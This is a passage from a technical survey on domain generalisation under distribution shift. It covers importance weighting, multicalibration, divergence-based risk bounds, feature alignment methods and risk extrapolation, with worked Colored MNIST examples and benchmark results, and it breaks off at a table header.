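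Ge and colleagues show that when the model does not contain the shared rule, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor while the weighted version, which needs a bounded density ratio, converges to the right one. They argue that modern models are large enough to nearly contain the true rule, which favours leaving the data unweighted. This argument is incomplete because they also cite a result that unweighted fitting is suboptimal for some richer classes that do contain the rule, and a large neural network may be closer to those classes than to a model with few parameters.

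Weighting may matter little for large networks. In small experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights affected image classifiers mainly early in training, and that they made little difference to test accuracy in three experiments on covariate shift. This is consistent with how group DRO behaves on networks that classify every training image correctly, because a loss close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by a weight.

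### Multicalibration

Importance weighting needs inputs from each test group before training. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, avoid this by preparing one predictor for a whole family of density ratios. They choose a class 𝒞 of functions of the input and train a predictor p, with values between 0 and 1, so that

|E_P[c(X) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α for every c in 𝒞.

A predictor that meets this condition is multicalibrated. If c equals 1 for women and 0 for men, for example, the condition limits the average error among women. (The stricter original definition also requires the predictions to be right on average among people who receive the same prediction.)

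The transfer argument takes one line. If a test group shares the outcome rule and its density ratio w is in 𝒞, then

|E_Q[Y − p(X)]| = |E_P[w(X) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α.

So the average prediction on the test group is within α of its average outcome, even though the learner never saw the group. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, restate this for ratios proportional to a function h in the class, and bound the error by α divided by the average of h over the training data. For the indicator of [0.5, 0.6] that average is 0.05, so the error is at most 20α, where 20 is again the coverage constant. If w is not in the class, the bound gains a term proportional to the distance from w to the nearest function in the class. Their version for several training groups requires the ratio of the test group to each training group to be near the class.

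With m training groups, even the affine hull allows variation in at most m − 1 directions. For test groups that the training data covers but that aren't mixtures of it, the learner chooses the directions, and a single training group can be enough.

The guarantee is about averages, however, so it is weaker than a bound on risk. If 𝒞 contains only functions of age, a predictor that gives everyone the average outcome for their age satisfies the condition. It will get the number of deaths right in any group that differs only in age, but it may be little help in predicting which patients will die. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves that a predictor satisfying the stricter form of the condition approaches the lowest possible risk on every test group in a family, provided the class is rich enough to contain the product of any of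 its functions with any of the family's density ratios.

The MCBoost algorithm turns an existing predictor into a multicalibrated one. It fits a regression from the class to the predictor's errors to find a function c that correlates with them. It then adjusts the predictions along c and repeats until no function in the class gives a violation larger than α.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 15-year mortality in two American health surveys. They trained on 20,050 adults from one survey, NHANES, and predicted deaths among 19,738 adults from another, NHIS, which sampled demographic groups at different rates. White respondents made up 43% of the NHANES group and 76% of the NHIS group. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, made the predictions, and MCBoost corrected them using ridge regression, a form of linear regression. They compared this with propensity weighting, a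 form of importance weighting that estimates the ratio and needs the NHIS inputs. The table gives errors in percentage points for the whole population and some of the 12 subgroups.

| Population | True mortality | NHANES average | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | +8.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
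| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Black | 18.9% | +4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

MCBoost reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 subgroups, and its estimates were closer to the true mortality than propensity weighting's in nine. Its estimate for the youngest adults was still nearly twice their true mortality. Both surveys sampled the same country, so the shared-rule assumption was about as plausible as it ever is.

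In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated how 31,319 people in online surveys differed from 20,000 in high-quality surveys, exaggerated that difference to create an extreme shift, and predicted how many had voted in 2014. MCBoost with ridge regression had low errors, competitive with those of propensity weighting. With decision trees, it did well when a tree had generated the shift but had considerable error when a logistic model had. The choice of 𝒞 therefore matters, and the learner has to make it before knowing the shift. In simulations by Ye and Li, trees handled irregularly shaped subgroups better than linear functions did. When they left the variables that define the groups out of both the groupings and the fitted corrections, MCBoost barely reduced the groups' average errors.

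### When groups do not share an outcome rule

The probability of an outcome given the inputs can differ between groups when the inputs omit a cause of the outcome. Suppose that among patients with identical scans, a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. If hospitals do not record smoking, the disease rate among patients with that scan is 20% at a hospital where half of them smoke and 26% at one where 80% do.

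Label shift is another common failure. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines it as a change in how common each outcome is, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays fixed. If a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it, a patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease where 10% of people have it, and an 89% chance where half do. The joint form of the coverage bound still works. The ratio of test to training frequency is 50/10 for the sick and 50/90 for the healthy, so C = 5.

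Colored MNIST shows why the assumption that all groups share a labelling rule needs checking. In one training group, colour matches the label in 80% of images. Shape and colour point to different labels in 35% of that group's images and in 70% of test images, so the training data covers the test inputs well, with no input more than twice as likely at test time as in that group. If the labelling rule were shared, predicting the label from colour would have a test error of at most 2 × 20% = 40%, but its actual test error is 90%.

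Arjovsky and colleagues discuss when to expect groups to share a rule. If people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, and the rule is likely to be stable across groups. If the input is an X-ray and the outcome is a biopsy result, the tumour produces both, and the rule may change.

With labelled data from two groups, one can test the assumption that the outcome depends on the input in the same way in both. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) explains that an ordinary two-sample test may reject only because the inputs differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) instead tests conditional independence, that is, whether the group still helps to predict the outcome once the input is known. In Colored MNIST it does, because colour is more reliable in one training group than in the other, so a large enough training sample would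 reveal the problem without any test images.

A failure to reject is weaker evidence. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum*, say only that methods based on covariate shift may then be plausible. The test also needs outcomes from both groups, so without data from the test group, the learner can compare only the training groups with one another. Two training hospitals with equal shares of smokers would pass, but a third hospital with more smokers would have a different outcome rule.

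## Test groups close to a mixture

Few real groups are exact mixtures of the training groups, but some may come close. The total variation distance to the hull limits how much worse a predictor can do on such a group. This distance is strict, though, because it counts every difference between two distributions, even those that affect no predictor under consideration. Albuquerque and colleagues bound the test risk with a distance that excludes such irrelevant differences.

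### A distance that depends on the predictors

Let ℋ be the set of predictors the learner may choose from (papers call it the hypothesis class), and suppose for now that they give yes/no answers. The ℋ-divergence between P and Q is the largest difference in how often a predictor in ℋ answers yes:

d(P, Q) = max over f in ℋ of |P(f(x) = 1) − Q(f(x) = 1)|.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) drop an extra factor of 2 from the original definition as inessential. They note that the divergence between any two distributions is zero if ℋ contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", and equals the total variation distance if ℋ contains every possible rule.

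Bounding risk requires slightly different events, because if r is the true rule, f errs exactly where f and r disagree. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore use the sets of inputs on which two members of ℋ disagree or, for predictors that output numbers, differ by more than some threshold. They define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any such set.

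Suppose each scan records a lesion's size and the scanner's serial number, and every predictor in ℋ uses only the size. A new hospital's scanner has a serial number that appears in no training scan, so the hospital's distribution is at total variation distance 1 from every mixture, and the coverage constant is infinite. But if the hospital's lesion sizes are distributed as in some mixture of the training hospitals, the new distance is zero. If the diagnosis also depends only on size, every predictor in ℋ has the same risk on the new hospital as on that mixture.

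The distance can also be small without being zero. Suppose a blood test gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in hospital A and between 0.5 and 1 in hospital B. Hospital C's readings cover the whole range evenly, but its instrument reports only whole hundredths. Every mixture of A and B is continuous and gives probability zero to any exact value such as 0.37, so C is again at total variation distance 1 from the hull. If ℋ contains only cut-off rules, which predict yes above some reading, any two of them disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs. C's probability for any interval is within 0.01 of the probability under an equal mixture of A and B, so C is at most 0.01 from the hull by this measure.

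### The bound and its four terms

Let P_λ be the mixture closest to the test group Q, with weights λ₁, …, λₘ. Albuquerque and colleagues prove that

R(f; Q) ≤ λ₁R(f; P₁) + … + λₘR(f; Pₘ) + γ + ε + M.

The weighted sum is the average of the training risks. The distance from Q to P_λ is γ, and the largest distance between any two training groups is ε. M is the average gap between the test group's outcome rule and the λ-weighted average of the training groups' rules. M is zero when all groups have the same outcome rule.

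On Colored MNIST, let ℋ contain every function of the shape and colour cues. The nearest mixture is again the 80% group alone. The cues conflict in 70% of test images, 35% of images in the 80% group and 30% in the 90% group, so γ = 0.35 and ε = 0.05. M is about 0.58, because the same pair of cues goes with different labels at test time. Adding γ, ε and M to the colour rule's 20% risk in the 80% group gives a bound of 118% on its test error, which is actually 90%. A learner can estimate the training risks and ε, which account for 25 of those points, but the other 93 come from γ and M, which depend on the test group.

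The inequality also requires ℋ to contain the outcome rules. Suppose the true rule is "yes" for positive inputs and "no" for negative ones, but ℋ contains only "always yes" and "always no". If all training inputs are negative and all test inputs are positive, all four terms are zero for "always no", yet it is wrong on every test input.

The bound includes ε because the proof compares the test group with each training group separately. Each comparison adds at most γ + ε, because any two training groups are within ε of each other and a mixture averages their probabilities, so every mixture is also within ε of every training group. If all groups share an outcome rule, these separate comparisons are unnecessary. The risk on P_λ is then the weighted sum of the training risks, so the test risk is at most that sum plus γ. In the blood test example, A and B have no readings in common, so ε = 1 and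 the published bound is useless, whereas the bound without ε allows an excess of one percentage point.

The ε term accounts for not knowing the mixture weights, since the risk on the nearest mixture can be up to ε higher than the average that ERM minimises. A learner who measures each group's risk separately does not need ε, because under a shared rule the worst training risk plus γ is also a valid bound, and it is never larger than the average plus γ + ε.

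M can be positive even for an exact mixture when the training groups have different outcome rules. It averages those rules with fixed weights, whereas the weights in a real mixture's rule change with the input, like those of Mansour and colleagues. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* mixes joint distributions, so its distance includes changes in the outcome rule.

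### Reference sets larger than the hull

Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, noticed that the proof uses only one property of mixtures. A mixture's average distance from the training groups is at most ε, the largest distance between any two training groups. Any set of distributions with this property can replace the hull, and γ then becomes the distance from the test group to the nearest member of the set. They show that every distribution within ε of all the training groups has the property, which covers the whole hull and usually much more. A distribution further than ε from every training group does not have the property.

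Their example uses cut-off rules and two training groups, one spread evenly over 0 to 2 and the other over 2 to 4. A distribution spread evenly over 1 to 3 is not a mixture of the two, but it is only 0.5 from each, while the training groups are 1 apart. This shows that the larger set contains distributions that are not mixtures, but not that the larger set is useful. Since 1 is the greatest possible distance, every distribution belongs to the set, and a bound that adds ε = 1 to an error rate is uninformative.

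The gain is clearer when the groups overlap. If the training groups are spread over 0 to 10 and 1 to 11, then ε = 0.1. A test group spread over 0.5 to 10.5 is 0.05 from the nearest mixture, so the original bound adds 0.15 to the average training risk. This test group belongs to the larger set, so γ falls to zero and the bound adds only 0.1. Even that is more than necessary, because the proof starts from the test group's distance to each training group, which is only 0.05. The larger set therefore improves a loose step in the proof and gives a simple condition, that the test group should be no further from the training groups than they are from each other.

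Sicilia and colleagues also replace M with a joint error, which is the lowest total error that one predictor in ℋ can achieve on a training group and the test group, averaged over the training groups. The outcome rules no longer have to belong to ℋ, and no single predictor has to do well on all the training groups at once. Dwork and colleagues show that a single training group is enough if all groups in a population are similar by a refined version of the divergence.

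### Aligning the training groups

A learner cannot measure γ or M, so it can lower the bound only by reducing the training risks and ε. Albuquerque and colleagues reduce both with a method called G2DM. An encoder network turns each image into a list of features. For each training group, a discriminator network learns to distinguish that group's features from the others'. The encoder learns to make the discriminators fail, while a classifier learns to predict the labels from the features. If the discriminators fail, the training groups' distributions are close together in the space of features, and the bound then applies in that space.

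On PACS, with each of the four picture styles held out in turn, G2DM averaged 73.6% accuracy and ERM 71.6%. Those models were selected using the held-out style. When only the training styles were used to decide when to stop training, G2DM's average fell to between 65.6% and 68.8%. In recognising three emotional states from brain signals, where each of 15 people was a group, G2DM scored 55.8% and ERM 52.0%, with models selected on training data alone.

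G2DM reduced the estimated distances between most pairs of training styles. It usually also reduced the distances from the held-out style to the training styles, although the encoder never saw the held-out style. Photographs were the exception, and G2DM also did worse than ERM when they were held out (88.1% against 90.0%).

Sicilia and colleagues point out that the set of distributions within ε of every training group shrinks as alignment reduces ε, so a test group that was inside it may end up outside, and γ may rise. Their remedy, DANNCE, changes half of the training images in small steps to make the groups easier to tell apart, while the encoder continues to align them. They compared it with ERM and with DANN, the standard method of alignment by a discriminator. They chose settings without using the test group and averaged the results over three runs.

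| Benchmark and network | ERM | DANN | DANNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

DANNCE gained less than one point over DANN in every case. Most of the improvement on PACS came from alignment. Neither method helped much on Office-Home, which has 65 categories, compared with seven in PACS.

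Alignment can also destroy the information that a classifier needs. An encoder that gives every image the same features aligns all groups perfectly, but no classifier can then do better than a constant guess, and the high training error would reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which alignment and low training error together guarantee failure on the test group. Training inputs are spread evenly over −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½, and test inputs are spread evenly over 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both groups. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs. Both groups are then spread evenly over 0 to 1, but training points have label 1 in the upper half and test points have it in the lower half. At each point, any classifier that uses these features is wrong for exactly one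 group, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The encoding therefore raises the lowest joint error, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, from zero to 100%.

This example concerns alignment with a test group whose unlabelled inputs are available. If the groups are all training groups, the learner has labels for each and can detect such a conflict, but it could not detect from the training data the same conflict with an unseen group.

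Alignment also conflicts with accuracy when an outcome is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease in one hospital and 50% in another. If the two hospitals have identical feature distributions, any classifier using those features diagnoses the same share of patients in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a more general bound. If features are perfectly aligned and the error on the training group is zero, the test error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' label distributions, a measure of how much they differ.

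*Joint covariate-alignment and concept-alignment* (2022) explains these failures with a bound that includes the mismatch between the best classifiers for the seen and unseen groups, given the features. Aligning the features alone does not reduce this mismatch, so the paper also aligns the classifiers, though it can do so only across the training groups. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training against discriminators is also unstable, partly because the discriminators become overconfident. Softening the group labels they train on raised average accuracy on rotated digits from 52.1% to 62.1%.

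### Defences of the hull assumption

Many papers remove γ by assuming that the test group is an exact mixture of the training groups. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to prove a bound on the test loss that involves only training groups. Its transfer measure from group A to group B is the largest amount by which a predictor's excess loss on B (its loss minus the lowest attainable) exceeds its excess loss on A. The bound includes half the largest transfer measure between two training groups, which can stand in for the unseen group because of the mixture assumption.

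Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks restrictive but write that it "generally holds", because a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth density. That approximation relies on being free to choose the number, centres and widths of the normal distributions, whereas in domain generalisation the training groups are fixed and only their weights can vary.

Two normal training groups with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 4 each have 16% of their probability between 1 and 3, and so does every mixture of them. A test group with mean 2 and the same standard deviation has 68% there. Cut-off rules at 1 and 3 disagree on exactly this interval, so γ is at least 0.52 even when only cut-off rules are considered. More generally, no normal distribution is a weighted sum of finitely many other normal distributions, even with negative weights. Chen and colleagues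 give normal training groups as a simple case where the assumption holds, but a normal test group satisfies it only if it is identical to one of the training groups.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2022) defend the assumption differently in *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization*. They argue that without it, nobody could guarantee performance on any possible unseen group, and domain generalisation would be "an unattainable goal". The need for a guarantee is not evidence that groups satisfy the assumption, and training data that cover a group give a guarantee even when the group lies outside the hull. Their method also makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because it aligns the groups' feature distributions until the hull shrinks to a point, and the true distribution of features then has to equal that point.

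Their experiments suggest that the assumption fits some groups better than others. On four collections of digit images, their method averaged 83.5%, 3.9 points above the next best. On MNIST-M, the collection they describe as unlike the others, it reached 63.9%, while the best competitor reached 66.5%.

*Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025), on labelling every pixel of an image, starts from a single training group and creates more by altering the images' colour and brightness. It sets γ to zero by assuming that any unseen group is a linear combination of these groups. But altered copies of the same scenes are unlikely to mix into a group of different scenes. The paper also requires only that the weights sum to 1, so some can be negative, while γ is zero only if a mixture with no negative weights matches the test group. It cites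 Albuquerque and colleagues for setting γ to zero, but they drop it only in a special case of their theorem. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025), which identifies radio transmitters from signals picked up by receivers that supplied no training data, keeps γ.

A more modest defence is that adding training groups makes a small γ more likely. Albuquerque and colleagues tested this on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections, by training on two collections instead of three. Accuracy fell in most cases, and on one collection it fell from 95.5% to 81.8% when they left out a particular training group. Leaving out a group also removes data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance to the hull.

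### Test error as the training data grows

If γ is large, more data from the same training groups may not help. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, suggest using the term "out-of-distribution" only for groups outside the hull of the training groups, not for every group missing from the training data. Their formal definition is stricter: the test group must be more than ε from every mixture. In the blood test example, ε is 1, so no test group could meet this definition.

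They trained networks on growing samples from one or two groups and measured the error on another group, with ten runs in most settings.

| Training groups | Test groups | Test error as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats, upright and rotated by 60° | Same classes, rotated by 30° to 150° | Fell for small rotations; for large ones it did not fall steadily and stayed high |
| Birds and cats, sharp and at blur level 3 | Same classes, blur levels 2 to 20 | Fell at low levels but not steadily at extreme ones |
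| Two pairs of classes, such as frog or horse | A different pair | Fell slightly or not at all |
| Digits at 0° and 30° | Digits at 15° to 60° | Fell, but more slowly and to a higher floor at larger angles |
| Sketches and art paintings | Cartoons | Fell exponentially |
| Photographs from one of two collections | The other collection | Fell steadily |

Tuning the training settings did not change the pattern for rotated birds and cats. Pre-training on other images lowered the error, but the error at 135° still rose as the training sample grew. Random cropping and flipping of the training images made the error worse for small samples and better for large ones.

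Zhang and colleagues conclude that more data helps inside the hull and may not help outside it. Their results show that more data can fail to help, but not that the hull determines when it does. A mixture of upright images and images rotated by 60° contains no images rotated by 30°, so the 30° test group is outside the hull, yet error on it fell with more data. When the training photographs came from a single collection, the hull was that one distribution, and error still fell on the other collection, which lies outside it. The experiments compare small shifts with large ones, and in several of the small shifts the test group lies between the training groups on a scale such as angle.

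The same is true of a test of ten training algorithms on digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, with one angle held out at a time. Most algorithms did well on the four middle angles, and all did poorly on 0° and 75°. None of the six groups is a mixture of the other five, but the middle angles have training angles on both sides.

The revised bound does not explain a rising error either. It adds γ + ε to the weighted training risks outside the hull and 2ε inside, where it is looser than the original bound, which adds only ε. It also contains no sample size. A large γ allows the error to stay high but does not predict that it will rise.

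On Colored MNIST, ERM's test error can rise as the training sample grows. A network that has learned nothing errs on half the test images, but with more data ERM approaches the rule that predicts the label from colour, which errs on 90% of them.

The error can also rise for a group inside the hull. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) trains on examples from the target group and another group. On tasks built from MNIST, CIFAR-10, PACS and DomainNet, target error first fell as the number of outside examples grew, then rose beyond a threshold. The same pattern appears in a simple calculation where a learner estimates the target group's average from ten observations, with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner pools these with observations from a second group that has the same spread but an average of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.100 with no outside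 observations, 0.090 with three and 0.216 with a hundred. The first few reduce the noise by more than they bias the estimate, but later the bias dominates. The target is one of the training groups, so it stays inside the hull, but the mixture in the pooled data moves further from it as outside observations are added.

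## Affine combinations with negative weights

The Colored MNIST test group is far from every mixture of the training groups, but it lies in their affine hull, where weights may be negative. A group in the affine hull can have a higher risk than every training group, but its risk is still exactly the weighted sum of the training risks, with the same weights that express the group in terms of the training groups.

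### When training risks determine the test risk

As before, let g(x, y) be a fixed predictor's loss and E_P g its risk on P. Suppose we know the predictor's m training risks and nothing else about g except that it is bounded. Then:

The training risks determine the test risk for every bounded g if and only if Q lies in the affine hull of P₁, …, Pₘ.

If Q is in the hull with weights λ₁, …, λₘ, the linearity of risk gives the test risk as λ₁E_P₁ g + … + λₘE_Pₘ g. For the converse, suppose the training risks do determine the test risk, so that two losses with the same list of m training risks always have the same test risk. Adding two losses adds their lists and their test risks, and multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies both. The function that turns the list into the test risk is therefore linear, and a linear function of m numbers is a weighted sum of them. So one set of weights satisfies

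E_Q g = λ₁E_P₁ g + … + λₘE_Pₘ g

for all bounded g. Now let g equal 1 on some set of pairs and 0 elsewhere. The equation then gives Q the same probability for that set as λ₁P₁ + … + λₘPₘ, and this holds for every set. Letting g equal 1 everywhere shows that the weights sum to 1, so Q is in the affine hull.

Even if losses are restricted to values between 0 and 1, the training risks determine the test risk for every loss only if the test distribution Q lies in the affine hull. If Q is outside it, some bounded function h averages zero in every training group but not in the test group. Once h is scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the loss ½ + h and the constant loss ½ both have a risk of ½ in every training group but different risks in the test group.

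To use the formula, a learner needs the weights, which depend on the test group. The one exception is a predictor with the same risk r in every training group. Its risk is r on every group in the affine hull, because the weights sum to 1.

If the loss is known, the new distribution may not need to lie in the affine hull, as was true of the convex hull. Suppose there is one training hospital, and a new hospital matches it except that its clerks record every sick patient as healthy and every healthy patient as sick. The affine hull of a single distribution contains only that distribution, so the new hospital's distribution lies outside it. But a classifier is wrong on the new records exactly when it is right on the old ones, so its error rate at the new hospital is 1 minus its error rate at the training hospital.

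### Negative probabilities

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues call any member of the affine hull a quasiprobability distribution, even if it assigns negative probabilities.

On Colored MNIST, putting weight a on the 90% group and 1 − a on the 80% group gives a colour-label agreement rate of 80% + a × 10%. The combination is a real distribution for any a from −8 to 2, which gives rates from 0% to 100%. At a = 3, the agreement rate would be 110%, so images whose colour disagrees with their label would have a total probability of −10%. The colour rule's risk would be 3 × 10% − 2 × 20% = −10%, which no group can have.

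In an example from Krueger and colleagues, each input consists of two independent bits. In the four training groups, the probabilities that the first and second bits equal 1 are (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). The affine combination with weight 2.5 on the first group and −0.5 on each of the others gives a probability of −0.7 that the second bit equals 1.

How far an affine combination can go outside the convex hull and still be a distribution depends on how much the training groups overlap. With two groups, (1 + a)P₂ − aP₁ is a distribution only if P₁ is never more than (1 + a)/a times P₂, so a can be at most 1/(C − 1), where C is the largest ratio of P₁ to P₂. On Colored MNIST, with the 90% group as P₁ and the 80% group as P₂, C is 9/8, so a can be as large as 8.

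If the training groups have no examples in common, C is infinite, and every negative weight produces a negative probability. Photographs and sketches are close to this case, since hardly any image could be both. The affine hull of the training styles in PACS therefore contains almost no real groups other than mixtures of those styles, so a guarantee for the affine hull adds very little to one for the convex hull.

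### The cost of large weights

In Colored MNIST, a rule's test error is the weighted sum of its errors on the two training groups, with weight −7 on the 90% group and 8 on the 80% group. The colour rule's test error is −7 × 10% + 8 × 20% = 90%. The shape rule's is −7 × 25% + 8 × 25% = 25%, and the reversed colour rule's is −7 × 90% + 8 × 80% = 10%.

These calculations use exact risks. If the two training risks have independent sampling errors of equal size, the weights multiply that error by √(7² + 8²), or about 10.6. For example, with 1,000 images from each training group, the colour rule's measured risk has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points in one group and 1.3 in the other, and the predicted test risk has a standard error of 12 points. Measuring the test risk directly on 1,000 test images would give a standard error of about 0.9 points. Predicting it that precisely would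 take about 160 times as many images from each training group.

Small departures from the assumption grow in the same way. If the digits in the 90% group were slightly messier, so that the shape rule erred on 26% of them instead of 25%, the weights would give a predicted test error of 18%. The actual test error would still be 25% if the test group's digits were unchanged.

### Risk Extrapolation

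Krueger and colleagues use negative weights to choose a predictor without knowing the test group. Their minimax version of Risk Extrapolation (MM-REx) minimises the risk on the worst affine combination whose weights are all at least λ_min, which may be negative. Write Rᵢ for the risk on group i. The objective has a closed form:

max Σ λᵢRᵢ = (1 − mλ_min) · maxᵢ Rᵢ + λ_min · (R₁ + … + Rₘ).

The worst combination gives the smallest allowed weight, λ_min, to every group except the one with the highest risk, which gets 1 − (m − 1)λ_min. For negative λ_min, the objective is the worst training risk plus |λ_min| times the sum of the gaps between the worst risk and each of the others. At λ_min = 0 this is group DRO. As λ_min falls towards −∞, the penalty on any gap grows without bound, so the objective stays finite only for predictors with equal risks in all training groups.

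On Colored MNIST, the objective is 20% + |λ_min| × 10% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule, whose error is the same in every training group. Once λ_min is below −0.5, shape has a lower objective than colour, and no other rule based on the two cues does better. At λ_min = −0.5, the combinations cover colour agreement rates from 75% to 95%, and at 75% colour is exactly as reliable as shape. The method therefore selects shape long before its combinations include the real test group, which would require λ_min = −7.

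The second version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the training risks:

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

When β = 0, this is the ERM objective with equally sized groups, and as β grows, it also forces the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues prefer it in practice because its gradients change more smoothly.

The smooth V-REx penalty eliminates reliance on colour only as its weight β goes to infinity. A predictor that follows colour with probability c when the two cues conflict, and shape otherwise, has an error of 25% − 15%c in the 90% group and 25% − 5%c in the 80% group. The V-REx objective is then 0.5 − 0.2c + 0.0025βc², which is smallest at c = 40/β for any β above 40. At β = 400 the predictor still follows colour in a tenth of conflicts, and its test error is 31.5%, compared with 25% for a predictor that uses only shape. MM-REx, whose penalty is proportional to the gap between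 the group errors rather than its square, drops colour completely at a finite strength.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found the same behaviour in trained models. They used a method from the physics of phase transitions, expanding each training objective for small reliance on a spurious feature. In their model, the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters, and the V-REx penalty grows with the fourth power of those parameters. Because the penalty is so weak near zero, it shrinks the weight on the spurious feature gradually and does not eliminate it at any finite strength. Penalties that grow with the square of the parameters can eliminate it at a finite strength. With Group DRO, reliance on the feature fell at first and then levelled off. These patterns appeared in linear models and small neural networks.

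### What equal risks can and cannot find

Equal risk across the training groups can extend to groups outside their affine hull if we know more about how the groups arise. Krueger and colleagues consider linear systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise, and each group results from fixing one input at some value. They assume that the inputs include all causes of the outcome and that the noise in the outcome is the same in every group. If the training data contains three different fixed values for every input, a linear predictor with equal squared error in all groups must use the true causal coefficients. Any other linear predictor has an error that is a quadratic function of the fixed value, so its error can be equal at no more than two values. Because the system is linear, the predictor with the causal coefficients also has the same error at new fixed values, even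 though those groups are outside the affine hull.

The assumption about noise matters. Suppose that an input X₁ causes the outcome, Y = X₁ + N_Y, and that a second input is an effect of it, X₂ = Y + N₂. Write σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² for the variances of X₁, N_Y and N₂. The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ then has squared error

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂².

If the groups differ only in σ₂², equal risks require b = 0, and the best remaining choice is a = 1, the causal rule. If they differ only in σ_Y², equal risks require b = 1, and the best remaining choice is a = 0, which predicts the outcome from its effect alone. The error of this second predictor is σ₂² regardless of σ_Y², so it protects against the kind of change seen in training, but it would fail in a group with a much larger σ₂².

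Krueger and colleagues treat the second case as a failure because they want the causal coefficients. They compared REx with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method for finding features on which one final classifier is best in every training group. In one task where the outcome's noise varied, the average squared error in the coefficients was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. REx treats a group with noisy outcomes the same as a group with a poor predictor, so it may raise its error on easy groups to match a hard one.

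Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, point out that the causal rule's risk can differ across groups when an unrecorded variable affects both an input and the outcome. Under their assumptions, the rule's loss gradients are still equal across groups, so they penalise the variance of the gradients. They prove an upper bound on the risk for every affine combination with weights above −η. The bound is the average risk plus a measure of how much the gradients differ and a term for differences in the outcome itself. The last two terms are multiplied by a factor proportional to 1 + mη, so the bound loosens as the allowed weights become more negative.

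In their simulation, the true coefficients on two inputs were 0 and 1. ERM estimated 0.91 and −1.02, REx 0.14 and 0.62, and the gradient penalty 0.01 and 0.95. These estimates need some caution because the printed equations would make the outcome zero for everyone when the hidden cause is present.

### Do these penalties beat ERM?

In the original Colored MNIST experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, MM-REx 66.1% and IRM 66.9%, while ERM reached 17.1% and group DRO 22.3%. However, Krueger and colleagues took their settings from the earlier work on IRM and marked the results that depended on tuning on the test set.

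They also changed how common the classes, digits or shades of colour were in each group. V-REx outperformed IRM in all three variants, but success depended heavily on the settings. In a random search over 340 combinations of settings with strong imbalance, IRM never beat guessing, and REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising it after about 100 passes through the data. If they raised it earlier, the network had not yet learned useful features, and the penalty pushed it towards a constant prediction. If they waited too long, the network memorised the training images, and its risks were close to zero in every group. The risks were then already nearly equal, so the penalty had no effect. Group DRO matches ERM on networks that fit every training image for the same reason.

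*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that tunes every method in the same way, and found that no algorithm beat ERM by a significant margin under equal conditions. The table gives accuracies for the usual procedure, which chooses settings on held-back data from the training groups. The DomainNet figures come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and the rest come from *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). DomainNet is a collection of pictures in six styles, and TerraIncognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places.

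| Benchmark | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
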